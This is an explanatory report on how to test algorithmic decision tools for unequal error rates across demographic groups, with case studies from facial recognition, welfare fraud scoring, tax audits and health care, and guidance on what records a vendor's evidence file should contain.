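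Treating non-significance as a pass also, perversely, makes a system more likely to pass when the tester recruits fewer people. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports a similar objection by the British professor Pete Fussey to an earlier evaluation, which used the same footage to test a different system. He argued that the sample was too small to support the police's claim of no significant bias at higher thresholds.

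### Two groups picked from six

The TPIR results at 55 raise a different problem, because whether the groups differ significantly depends on which test the evaluator runs. Black men had the highest rate, 94.3% with a standard error of 1.4 points, and white men the lowest, 86.5% with a standard error of 2.1 points. The laboratory compared all six groups at once using analysis of variance, which tests whether the group averages differ by more than chance would produce. The p-value was 0.15, so the laboratory reported no significant difference.

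The gap between Black and white men is 7.8 points, with a standard error of √(1.4² + 2.1²), or 2.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 13 points, and the p-value is about 0.002. These are the author's calculations from the laboratory's rounded figures.

That p-value is too small because its calculation assumes the pair was chosen in advance. Six groups form 15 pairs, and even if all six performed equally, the most extreme pair would look significant in roughly a third of tests. Zhang and Chu (2026) give the same warning in *Same Model, Different People* about a test of the most extreme pair in their own study. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of pairs, which gives about 0.04, still just below 0.05.

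The results differ partly because the six-group test also includes four groups with middling rates, which dilute the contrast. A second reason is that standard analysis of variance assumes that personal rates vary equally within each group, while the published standard errors imply that Black men's rates varied only half to two-thirds as much as those of the other groups. Welch's version of the six-group test, which doesn't make this assumption, gives a p-value of about 0.02. The laboratory already used Welch's method when it compared two groups.

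This is moderate evidence of a real difference in the test data. Correcting for 15 pairs is the minimum, because the laboratory also compared sexes, ethnic groups and age bands at several thresholds. A stricter correction would push the p-value back above 0.05. The difference also may not come from the algorithm, because more Black participants attended on 28 July than on other days, and that day had the highest TPIR of the five. But Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) notes that a separate Cambridge study also found the software better at identifying Black men than any other group, and that the difference was significant.

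The laboratory did not correct for multiple tests. At each threshold it reported eight tests, comparing two rates by sex, by ethnicity, by sex and ethnicity combined, and by age. Eight independent tests would give at least one false alarm about a third of the time. This is a good reason to be cautious about an isolated significant result, but it does not support the verdict of "equitable". A correction would have made that verdict easier to reach, because fewer differences would have counted as significant.

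### Smaller watchlists and one alert in 1,000

The police would normally use a much shorter watchlist than 180,000 images. The laboratory tested a long one because it produces more false alerts, which makes differences between groups easier to see. It then assumed that FPIR falls in proportion to the length of the list, so it divided the measured rate by 10 for 18,000 images and by 100 for 1,800. TPIR stays about the same.

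The laboratory considers a system equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups is inconsequential for the people affected. For false alerts, it used the limit suggested in police guidance, an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. At a threshold of 50, the system fails with 18,000 images, when the rate for Black women is 1 in 375, but passes with 1,800 images, when the rate is about 1 in 3,700.

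The laboratory did not apply this limit at a setting of 55 because the variation there was not significant. The rate for Black women with 18,000 images was about 1 in 1,200, which would have been just inside the limit. However, the standard error is as large as the estimate, so the 95% interval extends to about 1 in 400. The test therefore cannot show that Black women face fewer than one false alert in 1,000 at this setting.

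Scaling also leaves the ratio between groups unchanged. At 45, Black women's FPIR was about 40 times that of white people, and it is still about 40 times as high with 1,800 images. The laboratory calls that combination equitable because Black women's rate is then only about 1 in 2,000. That is defensible if the concern is how often an innocent person is stopped, but someone concerned with equal treatment may well disagree.

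The calculation also assumes that a real watchlist has the same demographic mix as the test list. NIST treats false matches within a demographic group separately from those between groups, and finds that false matches between groups also matter. A watchlist of mostly young Black men could therefore produce a different pattern of false matches from a list of the same length balanced across six groups.

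### Testing whether the gap is small enough

A deployer wants evidence that any gap is small, which ordinary significance testing cannot provide. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines whether shrinking a model changes its performance, therefore rules out in advance treating a failure to find a difference as proof of equivalence. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) is less careful. Its method issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the interval for each gap includes zero, which can easily happen when the sample is very small.

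Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester states the largest acceptable gap, called the margin, before seeing the data. The test starts by assuming that the true gap is at least that large, and the system passes only if the data rule this out. To pass, the 90% interval for the gap must lie entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because the method uses two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% risk of error. Drug regulators have long used equivalence testing to check that a generic medicine works like the original.

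In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) use this method in an audit with three possible verdicts. A system passes if the interval lies inside the margin and fails if it lies wholly outside. If the interval crosses the margin, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass and should lead to collecting more data. They applied the audit to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, and all 34 failed. The insurers quoted mostly non-white areas $34 to $158 a year more than white areas of comparable risk.

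With an illustrative margin of 5 points, the method gives different verdicts on two Corsight results at a threshold of 55, which the laboratory reported in the same way. The TPIR for men was 1.9 points higher than for women, with a 90% interval from −1.1 to 4.9 points. This just passes, so the data support a claim that the gap between the sexes is below 5 points. For the gap between Black and white men, the interval is 3.6 to 12 points, so the verdict is "insufficient information". Picking the most extreme pair is legitimate here because a claim that all groups are equivalent requires every pair to pass.

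Showing that a gap is small requires about as much data as detecting one. If the true miss rate is 20% in both groups, a study needs about 1,100 people who should be flagged in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 5 points. If the true gap is 2 points, it needs about 2,300 in each group, because the gap is closer to the 5-point limit.

The burden of proof can reasonably depend on who is testing. Singh and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor should try to prove a product unfair, while a company testing its own product may prefer to reverse the hypotheses so that it can conclude the product is fair. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls the first approach the optimist's, because it presumes fairness, and the second the pessimist's. If the law required 70% accuracy for every group, the optimist would reject a tool that scored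 below about 67% on a group of 1,000. With a group of ten, the optimist using the same formula would reject the tool only if it got four or fewer right.

Results close to a margin can also change with the numerical precision used to run the model. Zhang and Chu ran the same models on the same records using the lower-precision arithmetic common in commercial use. In an exploratory analysis, this changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts where the confidence interval included the margin, and none of the other 43.

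### Groups too small to test alone

Some groups will never be large enough, particularly combinations such as older women of one ethnicity. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum group size for a useful comparison of selection rates. If a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to show a disadvantage, even if every one of them is refused. For small groups above this minimum, the researchers replace the usual formula with a Bayesian calculation, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the likely rates. The resulting intervals are more reliable but still wide.

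Another approach is to use a hierarchical model, which estimates all the groups' rates together and pulls each one towards the overall average, most strongly where there is little data. In a simple version, the weight on a group's own rate is b² ÷ (b² + s²), where b is the typical variation between groups and s is the standard error of that group's rate.

Suppose a tool misses 15% of people on average, groups typically differ from this by 5 points, and one group has an observed miss rate of 30%. If that rate comes from 20 people, its standard error is about 10 points, the weight on the group's own rate is 0.19, and the pooled estimate is 18%. If it comes from 500 people, the weight is 0.86 and the estimate is 28%.

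The case for pooling is that separate estimates exaggerate differences in small or noisy groups, as *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) points out for health data. Medical statisticians use similar methods when a drug trial has many small subgroups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from repeated trials that these methods can predict results better than standard estimates.

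Pooling can, however, hide the bias that a test is meant to find. If the tool misses 30% of a small group, the model will pull that group's estimate towards everyone else's and hide much of the problem. Pooling can also make the intervals too narrow. In simulations of school test results, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that a standard hierarchical model was efficient but gave intervals that were too narrow, while an alternative gave less precise estimates with more realistic intervals. A vendor who uses pooling should therefore publish each group's raw counts beside the pooled estimates, so that a deployer can see how much each estimate depends on data from other groups.

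## Finding people's group and the right answer in live data

To calculate an error rate by group, an evaluator needs to know which group each person belongs to and what the right decision about them would have been. A vendor can choose test data that contain both, but a deployer's records often contain neither, because the deployer never asked people about their ethnicity or disability and nobody investigates the cases the tool doesn't flag.

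### Asking, linking and labelling

The most direct way to learn someone's group is to ask, but many people do not answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. LinkedIn invites its US members to state their race in a voluntary survey, and about 6% have done so, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. The company tried to correct for differences between members who answered and those who did not, but rejected this approach because the corrected results showed the direction of a bias without reliably showing its size.

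A high response rate reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose 70% of a group answer, which is the minimum DWP set for its own analysis. If a tool wrongly flags 10% of honest people who answer and 20% of honest people who do not, the false positive rate calculated from the survey data will be 10%, when the true rate is 13%.

A deployer can also link its cases to records that already list people's group. A Dutch case shows what this can add. From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency DUO helped choose which students to check for misuse of grants with a simple scoring rule based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Early investigations inferred students' backgrounds from their surnames. The national statistics office later supplied figures on their actual origins, and Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that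 these revealed a further gap. Even among students with a low risk score, inspectors visited those of non-European descent more often. The rule alone cannot easily explain this, so human selection may have added to the bias.

Linking records can also miss many people. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) tried to match US taxpayers to the North Carolina voter register by name and address, and found a unique match for only 47%. They reweighted the matched people to resemble the US population, but this can correct only for differences that appear in the records.

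Observers can also assign groups, for instance from photographs. Their labels record how a person appears to others, which is useful if the worry is that staff treat people differently by appearance, but the labels may not match how people describe themselves. The choice of method can change the result considerably. *Principled Frequentist Estimation* compares two methods on applications for small business loans through the US marketplace Lendio. The estimated racial gap in approval rates was 2.3 percentage points when race was inferred from images and 1.4 points when it was inferred from names and addresses.

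If no group data exist, an evaluator can still look for clusters of people whom the tool treats unusually. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried this on the DUO rule in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. Their software divided students by their recorded features and searched for the cluster that the rule most often scored as high risk. It found students who were more often in vocational education, lived near their parents and were aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. The linked statistics confirmed that this profile matched the disadvantaged students of non-European origin. Without those statistics, people would have had to investigate further to work out whether the cluster overlapped with a protected group.

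### Inferring group from name and address

US companies that offer credit cards or car loans generally may not require applicants to state their race, yet they must show that they do not discriminate by race. Analysts and regulators have therefore often used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. A US regulator used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics objected that the method exaggerated the gap between racial groups.

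Here is one inference with invented numbers. Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black, and a Black person is three times as likely as anyone else to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's share of the surname by its relative chance of living there, then divides by the total:

probability that the applicant is Black = (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 67%.

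In a country that is 12% Black, this neighbourhood would be about 29% Black. Neither the name nor the address alone makes it likely that the applicant is Black, but each raises the probability well above 12%, so together they make it likely.

The multiplication is valid only if, within each group, surname is unrelated to where a person lives. Osoba and colleagues think this condition probably doesn't hold in practice. For example, if Black people with this surname were concentrated in this neighbourhood, 67% would be too low.

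The probabilities can still be fairly accurate on average. Elzayn and colleagues used a version that adds first names, and compared its probabilities with the race North Carolina voters had reported. The two generally agreed, although the method seemed to underestimate the share of Black people among taxpayers who claimed a credit for low earners. Few individuals could be classified with confidence. About 12% of Americans are Black, but the method gave only 4.4% of taxpayers at least a 90% probability of being Black.

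BISG needs census tables showing how common each surname is in each group, and many countries don't have them. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces these tables with lists of names typical of each group. This worked as well as standard BISG on voters in Florida and North Carolina, and the researchers also applied it to religious sects in Lebanon.

### Sorting people or weighting them

An evaluator can use these probabilities to assign each person entirely to their most likely group. The evaluator can also divide each person between the groups by probability, so that the applicant above counts as 0.67 of a person in the Black group and 0.33 in the other. The two methods can give very different answers from the same data.

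*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why with two invented neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The evaluator knows only where each applicant lives. The first two lenders in the table come from the paper. The third reverses the second, and the weighted estimates follow from the same figures.

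| Lender's approvals | True gap in approval rates (A minus B) | Estimate from sorting | Estimate from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the rich neighbourhood, nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poor: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Rich: 80% of A, 70% of B. Poor: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

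Sorting puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood in group A and everyone in the poor one in group B, so the gap between neighbourhoods is treated as the gap between groups. The 30 successful applicants from group B in the rich neighbourhood raise group A's approval rate, and the 30 rejected applicants from group A in the poor neighbourhood lower group B's. Sorting is sound if it puts nearly everyone in the right group. Otherwise, it gives the right gap only if opposite errors cancel.

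Weighting measures the gap correctly for the first lender because that lender treats neighbours alike. Weighting assumes that people with the same name and address have the same chance of approval whatever their group. The third lender breaks this assumption by favouring group A over its neighbours in group B, so weighting understates the gap. This weakness matters because many audits are meant to detect unequal treatment of otherwise similar people.

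Real data showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million US mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was known, and inferred race from location alone. Sorting overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the probability required for sorting from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement, and the share of unclassified people rose from 6.5% to 63%. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) recounts other studies that found errors in both directions, so an evaluator cannot assume that an inferred gap is too large.

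Weighting is more reliable if the evaluator infers people's group from all the information the model uses. Because the model gives the same output to people with identical information, the assumption behind weighting then holds for the share of each group flagged. It may not hold for error rates, because these also depend on the right answer, which can differ between groups even when the recorded information is the same.

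Later methods replace this assumption with others. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, address and other recorded characteristics. In a test on North Carolina voters, its method cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption would fail if, say, staff treated applicants with distinctively Black names worse than other Black applicants.

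Elzayn and colleagues were more cautious and calculated a range for the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others. They studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014, of which the tax authority had selected about 780,000 for ordinary audits. Weighting gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. They also fitted a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability of being Black, and its slope implied a gap of 1.34 points. This method assumes that, within each racial group, people with a higher inferred probability of being Black are no more likely to face an audit.

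Both assumptions failed when checked against the voter records. Black taxpayers faced more audits than others with the same inferred probability, so weighting gave too small a gap. Within each group, taxpayers with a higher inferred probability also faced more audits, so the straight line gave too large a gap. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, which means the authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Bounds calculated without using the voter records this way could not establish which group faced more audits.

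A vendor or deployer that reports gaps based on inferred groups should therefore say which estimator it used and test the estimator's assumption on some people whose group is known. A few thousand self-reports may be too unrepresentative to measure a gap directly, but they can show whether an inferred gap is likely to be too large or too small.

### Privacy and Article 4a

Osoba and colleagues warn that when an organisation collects group data, someone could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results, the organisation could reuse the data to discriminate, and people could lose trust in it. These harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect.

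The argument for measuring gaps between groups is that nobody can correct a gap they don't know about. The US tax authority does not record race, yet it audited Black taxpayers at a much higher rate than others. DUO's rule did not use ethnic origin either. Its bias went unnoticed for over ten years, and the agency used the rule to score more than 350,000 students before the Dutch government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. The argument is strong, but it does not require every deployer to keep a list of people's ethnicities.

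LinkedIn divides the information between two teams. One holds the estimated probabilities that each person belongs to each group, and the other holds the model's scores and the outcomes. Software combines the two in encrypted form and reveals only group-level results, and the company then deletes the individual estimates. A national statistics office can provide a similar separation with better data, as in the Dutch case, and this is probably the best option where it exists. However, protecting people's data can prevent some checks. A Swedish supervisory body released benefit data in five separate versions, each with one characteristic such as sex or foreign background. Nobody could link the versions to check results for women with a foreign background.

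EU law now gives deployers limited permission to process such data. Data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally made an exception for bias testing, but only for vendors of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both vendors and deployers of other AI systems. The regulation's stated reason is that bias can also come from what a deployer does with a system.

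The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The European Commission had proposed the weaker test of "necessary", but the Council and the Parliament insisted on the stricter one, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For deployers, and for vendors of systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

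Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and strong security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
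- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The permission in Article 4a covers only vendors and deployers, so independent researchers, journalists and campaign groups would need another legal basis. The ban on access by other parties also makes outside audits harder. A deployer that finds a gap could presumably send the vendor its group totals, but not the individual ethnicity records the vendor might want for retraining. The article does not specify whether a contractor who tests the system for the deployer counts as another party.

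Inferring ethnicity from names probably does not avoid these rules, because the estimates are also data about ethnic origin. Age and sex are not special categories, as Holstege and colleagues point out. A deployer therefore cannot cite this restriction as a reason for not comparing age groups or the sexes. The permission for deployers also does not require them to test.

### The cases nobody checks

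A deployer that knows everyone's group still needs to know the right answer in each case. Fraud investigators usually look only at flagged cases, so the deployer can calculate precision but cannot tell how many fraudulent cases the tool missed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 benefit applications, and investigators confirm that 400 of the flags were right, so its precision is 40%. The deployer then checks a random sample of 300 of the other 9,000 applications and finds 6 that the tool should have flagged. That is 2%, which implies about 180 missed cases among the 9,000. The tool therefore missed about 180 of the 580 applications it should have flagged, a false negative rate of about 31%.

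Six cases are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% interval suited to small counts runs from about 65 to 390 missed cases, so the false negative rate could be from 14% to 49%. The false positive rate is much more certain, at between 6.3% and 6.5%, because the tool wrongly flagged 600 people and the total who should not be flagged is over 9,000 whether it missed 65 cases or 390. A modest random check may therefore be enough to compare false positives between groups, even though it provides little information about missed cases.

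Random checks helped reveal a disparity between women and men in Sweden, where the social insurance agency used a model to choose which parents to investigate after they claimed benefits for looking after a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which the model had chosen 5,082 and the agency had chosen 1,047 at random. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes in their applications than men, yet the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. Women who had made no mistake were 1.7 times as likely to be investigated as men who had made no mistake.

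A deployer that investigated only flagged cases would have got a misleading impression of how the model treated people with a foreign background. In those cases, flags on them were 1.2 times as likely to be correct as flags on people with a Swedish background. The random sample made it possible to estimate false positives, and people with a foreign background who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts with a Swedish background.

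The Swedish agency later designed its own fairness test, but it was weak. The test compared each group's share of the cases the model selected with its share of the random sample. The model failed only if a group's share had doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points. If women made up half of the random sample, the model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency stopped using the model in 2025 during an inspection by the data protection authority. The agency said it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the new EU rules.

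### Random checks that cover small groups

A simple random sample contains few people from small groups. Suppose group B makes up 1,800 of the 9,000 unflagged applications in the example. About 60 of the 300 checks would be on group B applications, and at a miss rate of 2% those 60 checks would find about one missed case. The total number missed in group B could then be anywhere from almost none to about 160.

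The deployer can instead draw a separate random sample from each group (stratified sampling). Suppose it checks 150 people from each group and finds 3 missed cases in group A and 6 in group B. To estimate the total number of missed cases, it has to multiply each group's count by the number of people each checked person in that group represents.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged applications | 7,200 | 1,800 |
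| Checked at random | 150 | 150 |
| Applications each check represents | 48 | 12 |
| Missed cases found | 3 | 6 |
| Estimated missed cases | 144 | 72 |

The estimated total is 216 missed cases. Without weights, the deployer would treat group B as half of all applicants and get 270 (9 findings ÷ 300 checks × 9,000 applications). The extra checks narrow the range for group B, but it still runs from about 27 to 153 missed cases. More checks near the threshold may also help, since missed cases are often common there. But each check among the lowest scores then represents many applications, so a single finding can change the total sharply.

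The checks also have to be equally thorough for everyone. If staff know that the tool did not flag a case, they may look less closely and find less. DWP reduces this risk by mixing random cases with flagged ones and not showing staff the scores. The US tax authority's random audits examine nearly every line of a return, whereas its ordinary audits often cover only a few issues.

Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these random audits to test whether Black taxpayers faced more ordinary audits because they underpaid more. The random audits showed how underpayment varied within each racial group, and the ordinary audits showed who was selected. Among claimants of the tax credit for low earners, Black taxpayers were more likely to be audited than others who had underpaid by similar amounts. Ordinary audit records alone could not have shown this, because they omit people who underpaid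 and escaped an audit.

Random checks burden people whom nobody suspects, but they spread the burden evenly. When journalists first reported the bias at DUO, the Dutch education minister ordered the agency to select students living away from home for checks only by random sample, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

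Even a perfect random sample cannot help if the deployer records the wrong thing as the right answer. The best-known example comes from a 2019 study of US health care. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra help for people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and hospitals used this as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

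In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the algorithm's scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test against recorded costs would have found little bias. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year, partly because they had less access to it. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that led to automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

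The researchers then simulated choosing patients by health instead, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. Black patients' share of those chosen for help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Working with the vendor, the researchers tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, by 84%.

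A second measure, closer to the programme's purpose than the one the algorithm predicted, exposed the problem. A deployer can run the same check by taking people with equal scores and comparing the groups on a measure the vendor did not use as its target. An employer whose tool predicts managers' ratings, for instance, could compare the groups' sales figures or error counts, although these may also be biased.

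The tax study is a more recent example of how the choice of target can create a gap. The authority's main programme for auditing claimants of the credit looks for overclaimed tax credits. Elzayn and colleagues found that simulated audits with this aim selected Black claimants at higher rates than others, while simulated audits aimed at the largest total underpayments selected them at lower rates. The largest underpayments came mostly from people hiding business income, who were disproportionately non-Black. Targeting total underpayment would recover more money, but each audit would cost more.

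Honest mistakes can also be labelled as fraud. To estimate fraud in the Swedish parental benefit, the agency checked a random sample and counted an application as fraudulent if it led to two or more days of incorrect payments. Nobody had established that the parents intended to cheat. Lighthouse Reports calculated that this rule classed nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes as deliberate, while a limit of four days would have classed just over 6% as deliberate.

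## What the vendor should document

A deployer told only that a tool showed no bias cannot know whether the testers guessed people's ethnicity from their surnames, how many people they checked, or whether they treated past staff decisions as the right answers. The deployer can find this out only from the vendor's records, which official forms do not always require. In the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *Data Ethics Review Checklist*, the sample answer to a question about bias testing is that a fraud-detection model, tested on rural and urban applicants, "showed no statistical bias". An agency could give the same answer without knowing the model's error rates.

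### The contents of an evidence file

A vendor can support its claim with an evidence file, a set of records that a deployer can compare with its own planned use. The table lists what the file should contain.

| Item | What it lets the deployer check |
|---|---|
| Exact version, configuration and threshold | Whether the tested tool is the one on offer, set up as the deployer will use it |
| Intended and excluded uses | Whether the vendor tested the tool for the planned use |
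| Origin, dates and composition of the test data | How closely the people in the test resemble those the deployer serves |
| How the testers assigned groups and ground truth | Whether inferred groups or doubtful records could have hidden or created a gap |
| Counts, error rates and intervals for each group and combination | How large the gaps are, and how large they could be |
| Failed and abandoned tests | Whether the vendor picked the best of several results |
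| Each mitigation, with results before and after | What the change improved, and for whom it made things worse |
| Known limits | Where the vendor itself expects the tool to fail |
| Who ran the tests and who paid | Who had a reason to want a good result |
| Changes that void the results | When the deployer needs a new test |

All the other figures depend on the version and threshold, neither of which DWP published for its benefits model.

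Counts are more useful than rates alone because a reader can use them to check the arithmetic. A worked example in the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* contains an inconsistency that is much easier to spot from the counts than from the percentages. In the example, a system approves 45 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. The impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, is therefore 0.67. Under US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 calls for scrutiny. But the counts behind the guidebook's error rates imply 47 approvals in group A (42 right and 5 wrong) and 45 in group B (30 right and 15 wrong). Those counts give an impact ratio of 0.96, well above that threshold, even though the system turns down 40% of qualified people in group B and 16% in group A. The example seems to combine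 figures that were made up separately.

A deployer needs to see failed tests because a vendor who tests often enough will eventually get a pass. Suppose a test has an even chance of detecting a real gap. If the vendor runs it on four fresh samples, there is a 94% chance that at least one run will miss the gap. The vendor could then report that run truthfully and leave out the others. The deployer also needs to see abandoned tests, since testers may stop when early results look bad. If they stopped for a good reason, such as too few people in a group, the file should include it.

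It also helps to know how the vendor is paid. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a US trial in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance programme, will approve treatments in advance. The vendors' pay depends partly on savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and clinician review raised the figure to 84%, so clinicians overturned more than half of the AI's non-approvals. This does not prove that the payment scheme caused the errors, but a buyer who knew about the scheme would have good reason to look closely at wrongful denials.

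### One sentence rewritten as a record

Suppose the city's vendor describes its tool as "independently tested, no significant bias found". A complete record of that test might look like the following example. Its details and figures are all invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2.1, standard configuration, threshold 0.62 |
| Intended use | Choosing new housing benefit applications for an investigator to check |
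| Excluded uses | Refusing or stopping payments automatically; reviewing existing claims |
| Test data | 11,600 applications from two cities, January 2023 to December 2025, all from the cities' random checks |
| Ground truth | An overpayment above $500, established by an investigator who did not see the score. A second investigator repeated 500 checks and agreed on 93% |
| Groups | Sex and country of birth, as stated by applicants; 1,100 did not answer |
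| Limit set in advance | A gap below 5 percentage points in each error rate between any two groups |
| Failed and abandoned tests | Version 3.1 failed in March 2026. The testers dropped a comparison by disability because only 31% of applicants had answered the question |
| Mitigation | The vendor removed time at current address as an input and retrained the model. Among women born abroad, false positives fell from 135 to 99 out of 900, and missed cases rose from 20 to 24 out of 100 |
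| Known limits | No paper applications; fewer than 50 applicants under 21 |
| Tester and funding | A university laboratory, for a fixed fee from the vendor. The laboratory chose the sample and may publish the results |
| Results lapse if | The vendor retrains the model, the deployer changes the threshold or application form, or more than 40% of applicants were born abroad |

The record also needs the results for each combination of groups, here with 95% intervals in brackets.

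| Group | Missed, of those who should be flagged | False negative rate | Flagged, of those who should not be | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women born in the country | 84 of 400 | 21% (17–25) | 252 of 3,600 | 7.0% (6.2–7.8) |
| Men born in the country | 80 of 400 | 20% (16–24) | 270 of 3,600 | 7.5% (6.6–8.4) |
| Women born abroad | 24 of 100 | 24% (16–32) | 99 of 900 | 11.0% (9.0–13.0) |
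| Men born abroad | 33 of 150 | 22% (15–29) | 108 of 1,350 | 8.0% (6.6–9.4) |
| Did not answer | 25 of 110 | 23% (15–31) | 99 of 990 | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) |

The vendor's original sentence could be true of this test. If the laboratory had compared only women with men, it would have found false positive rates of 7.8% for women and 7.6% for men, which do not differ significantly. But the tool wrongly flagged women born abroad 1.6 times as often as women born in the country. That gap is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 6.2, and it remains significant after correcting for the ten possible pairs of groups.

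The vendor also cannot say that the tool meets the limit of 5 points. The 90% interval for this gap, which an equivalence test uses, runs from 2.1 to 5.9 points, so the verdict is "insufficient information". The gaps in missed cases are no larger but much less certain. An accurate summary would be: "At a threshold of 0.62, version 3.2.1 wrongly flagged 11% of women born abroad and 7% of women born in the country. The test does not show that the gap is below 5 points."

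The city can use the counts to calculate measures that the vendor did not. Precision, for example, is 43% for women born abroad and 56% for women born in the country. The city can also see that both versions of the tool were tested on the same 900 applications. The vendor knew the first result when it changed the model, so the retest may make the mitigation look better than it is.

### What official formats require

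The best-known formats for such records date from 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, collection method, contents and suitable uses. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a trained model's intended uses and limits. They wanted each card to give results by group and by combination of groups, with confidence intervals where possible. A deployer needs both documents, because results by group are hard to interpret unless the deployer knows whose cases produced them.

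The EU's AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to write technical documentation for the authorities and to give deployers less detailed instructions for use. The technical documentation covers the system's version and intended purpose, the main characteristics of the test data, accuracy for particular groups and the measures used to look for discriminatory effects. It also includes all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, so it should reveal any failed tests. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and known circumstances that create risks, but they need to give performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". The Act does not explicitly require vendors to report the number of people tested in each group or confidence intervals, so a vendor might comply by giving only percentages. A deployer should ask for the relevant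 test reports as well as the instructions.

A US federal disclosure rule for clinical prediction tools is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers these tools, such as sepsis alerts, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these attributes to a nutrition label. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's developer, funding source, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data among them. The attributes also cover validation, performance and monitoring plans.

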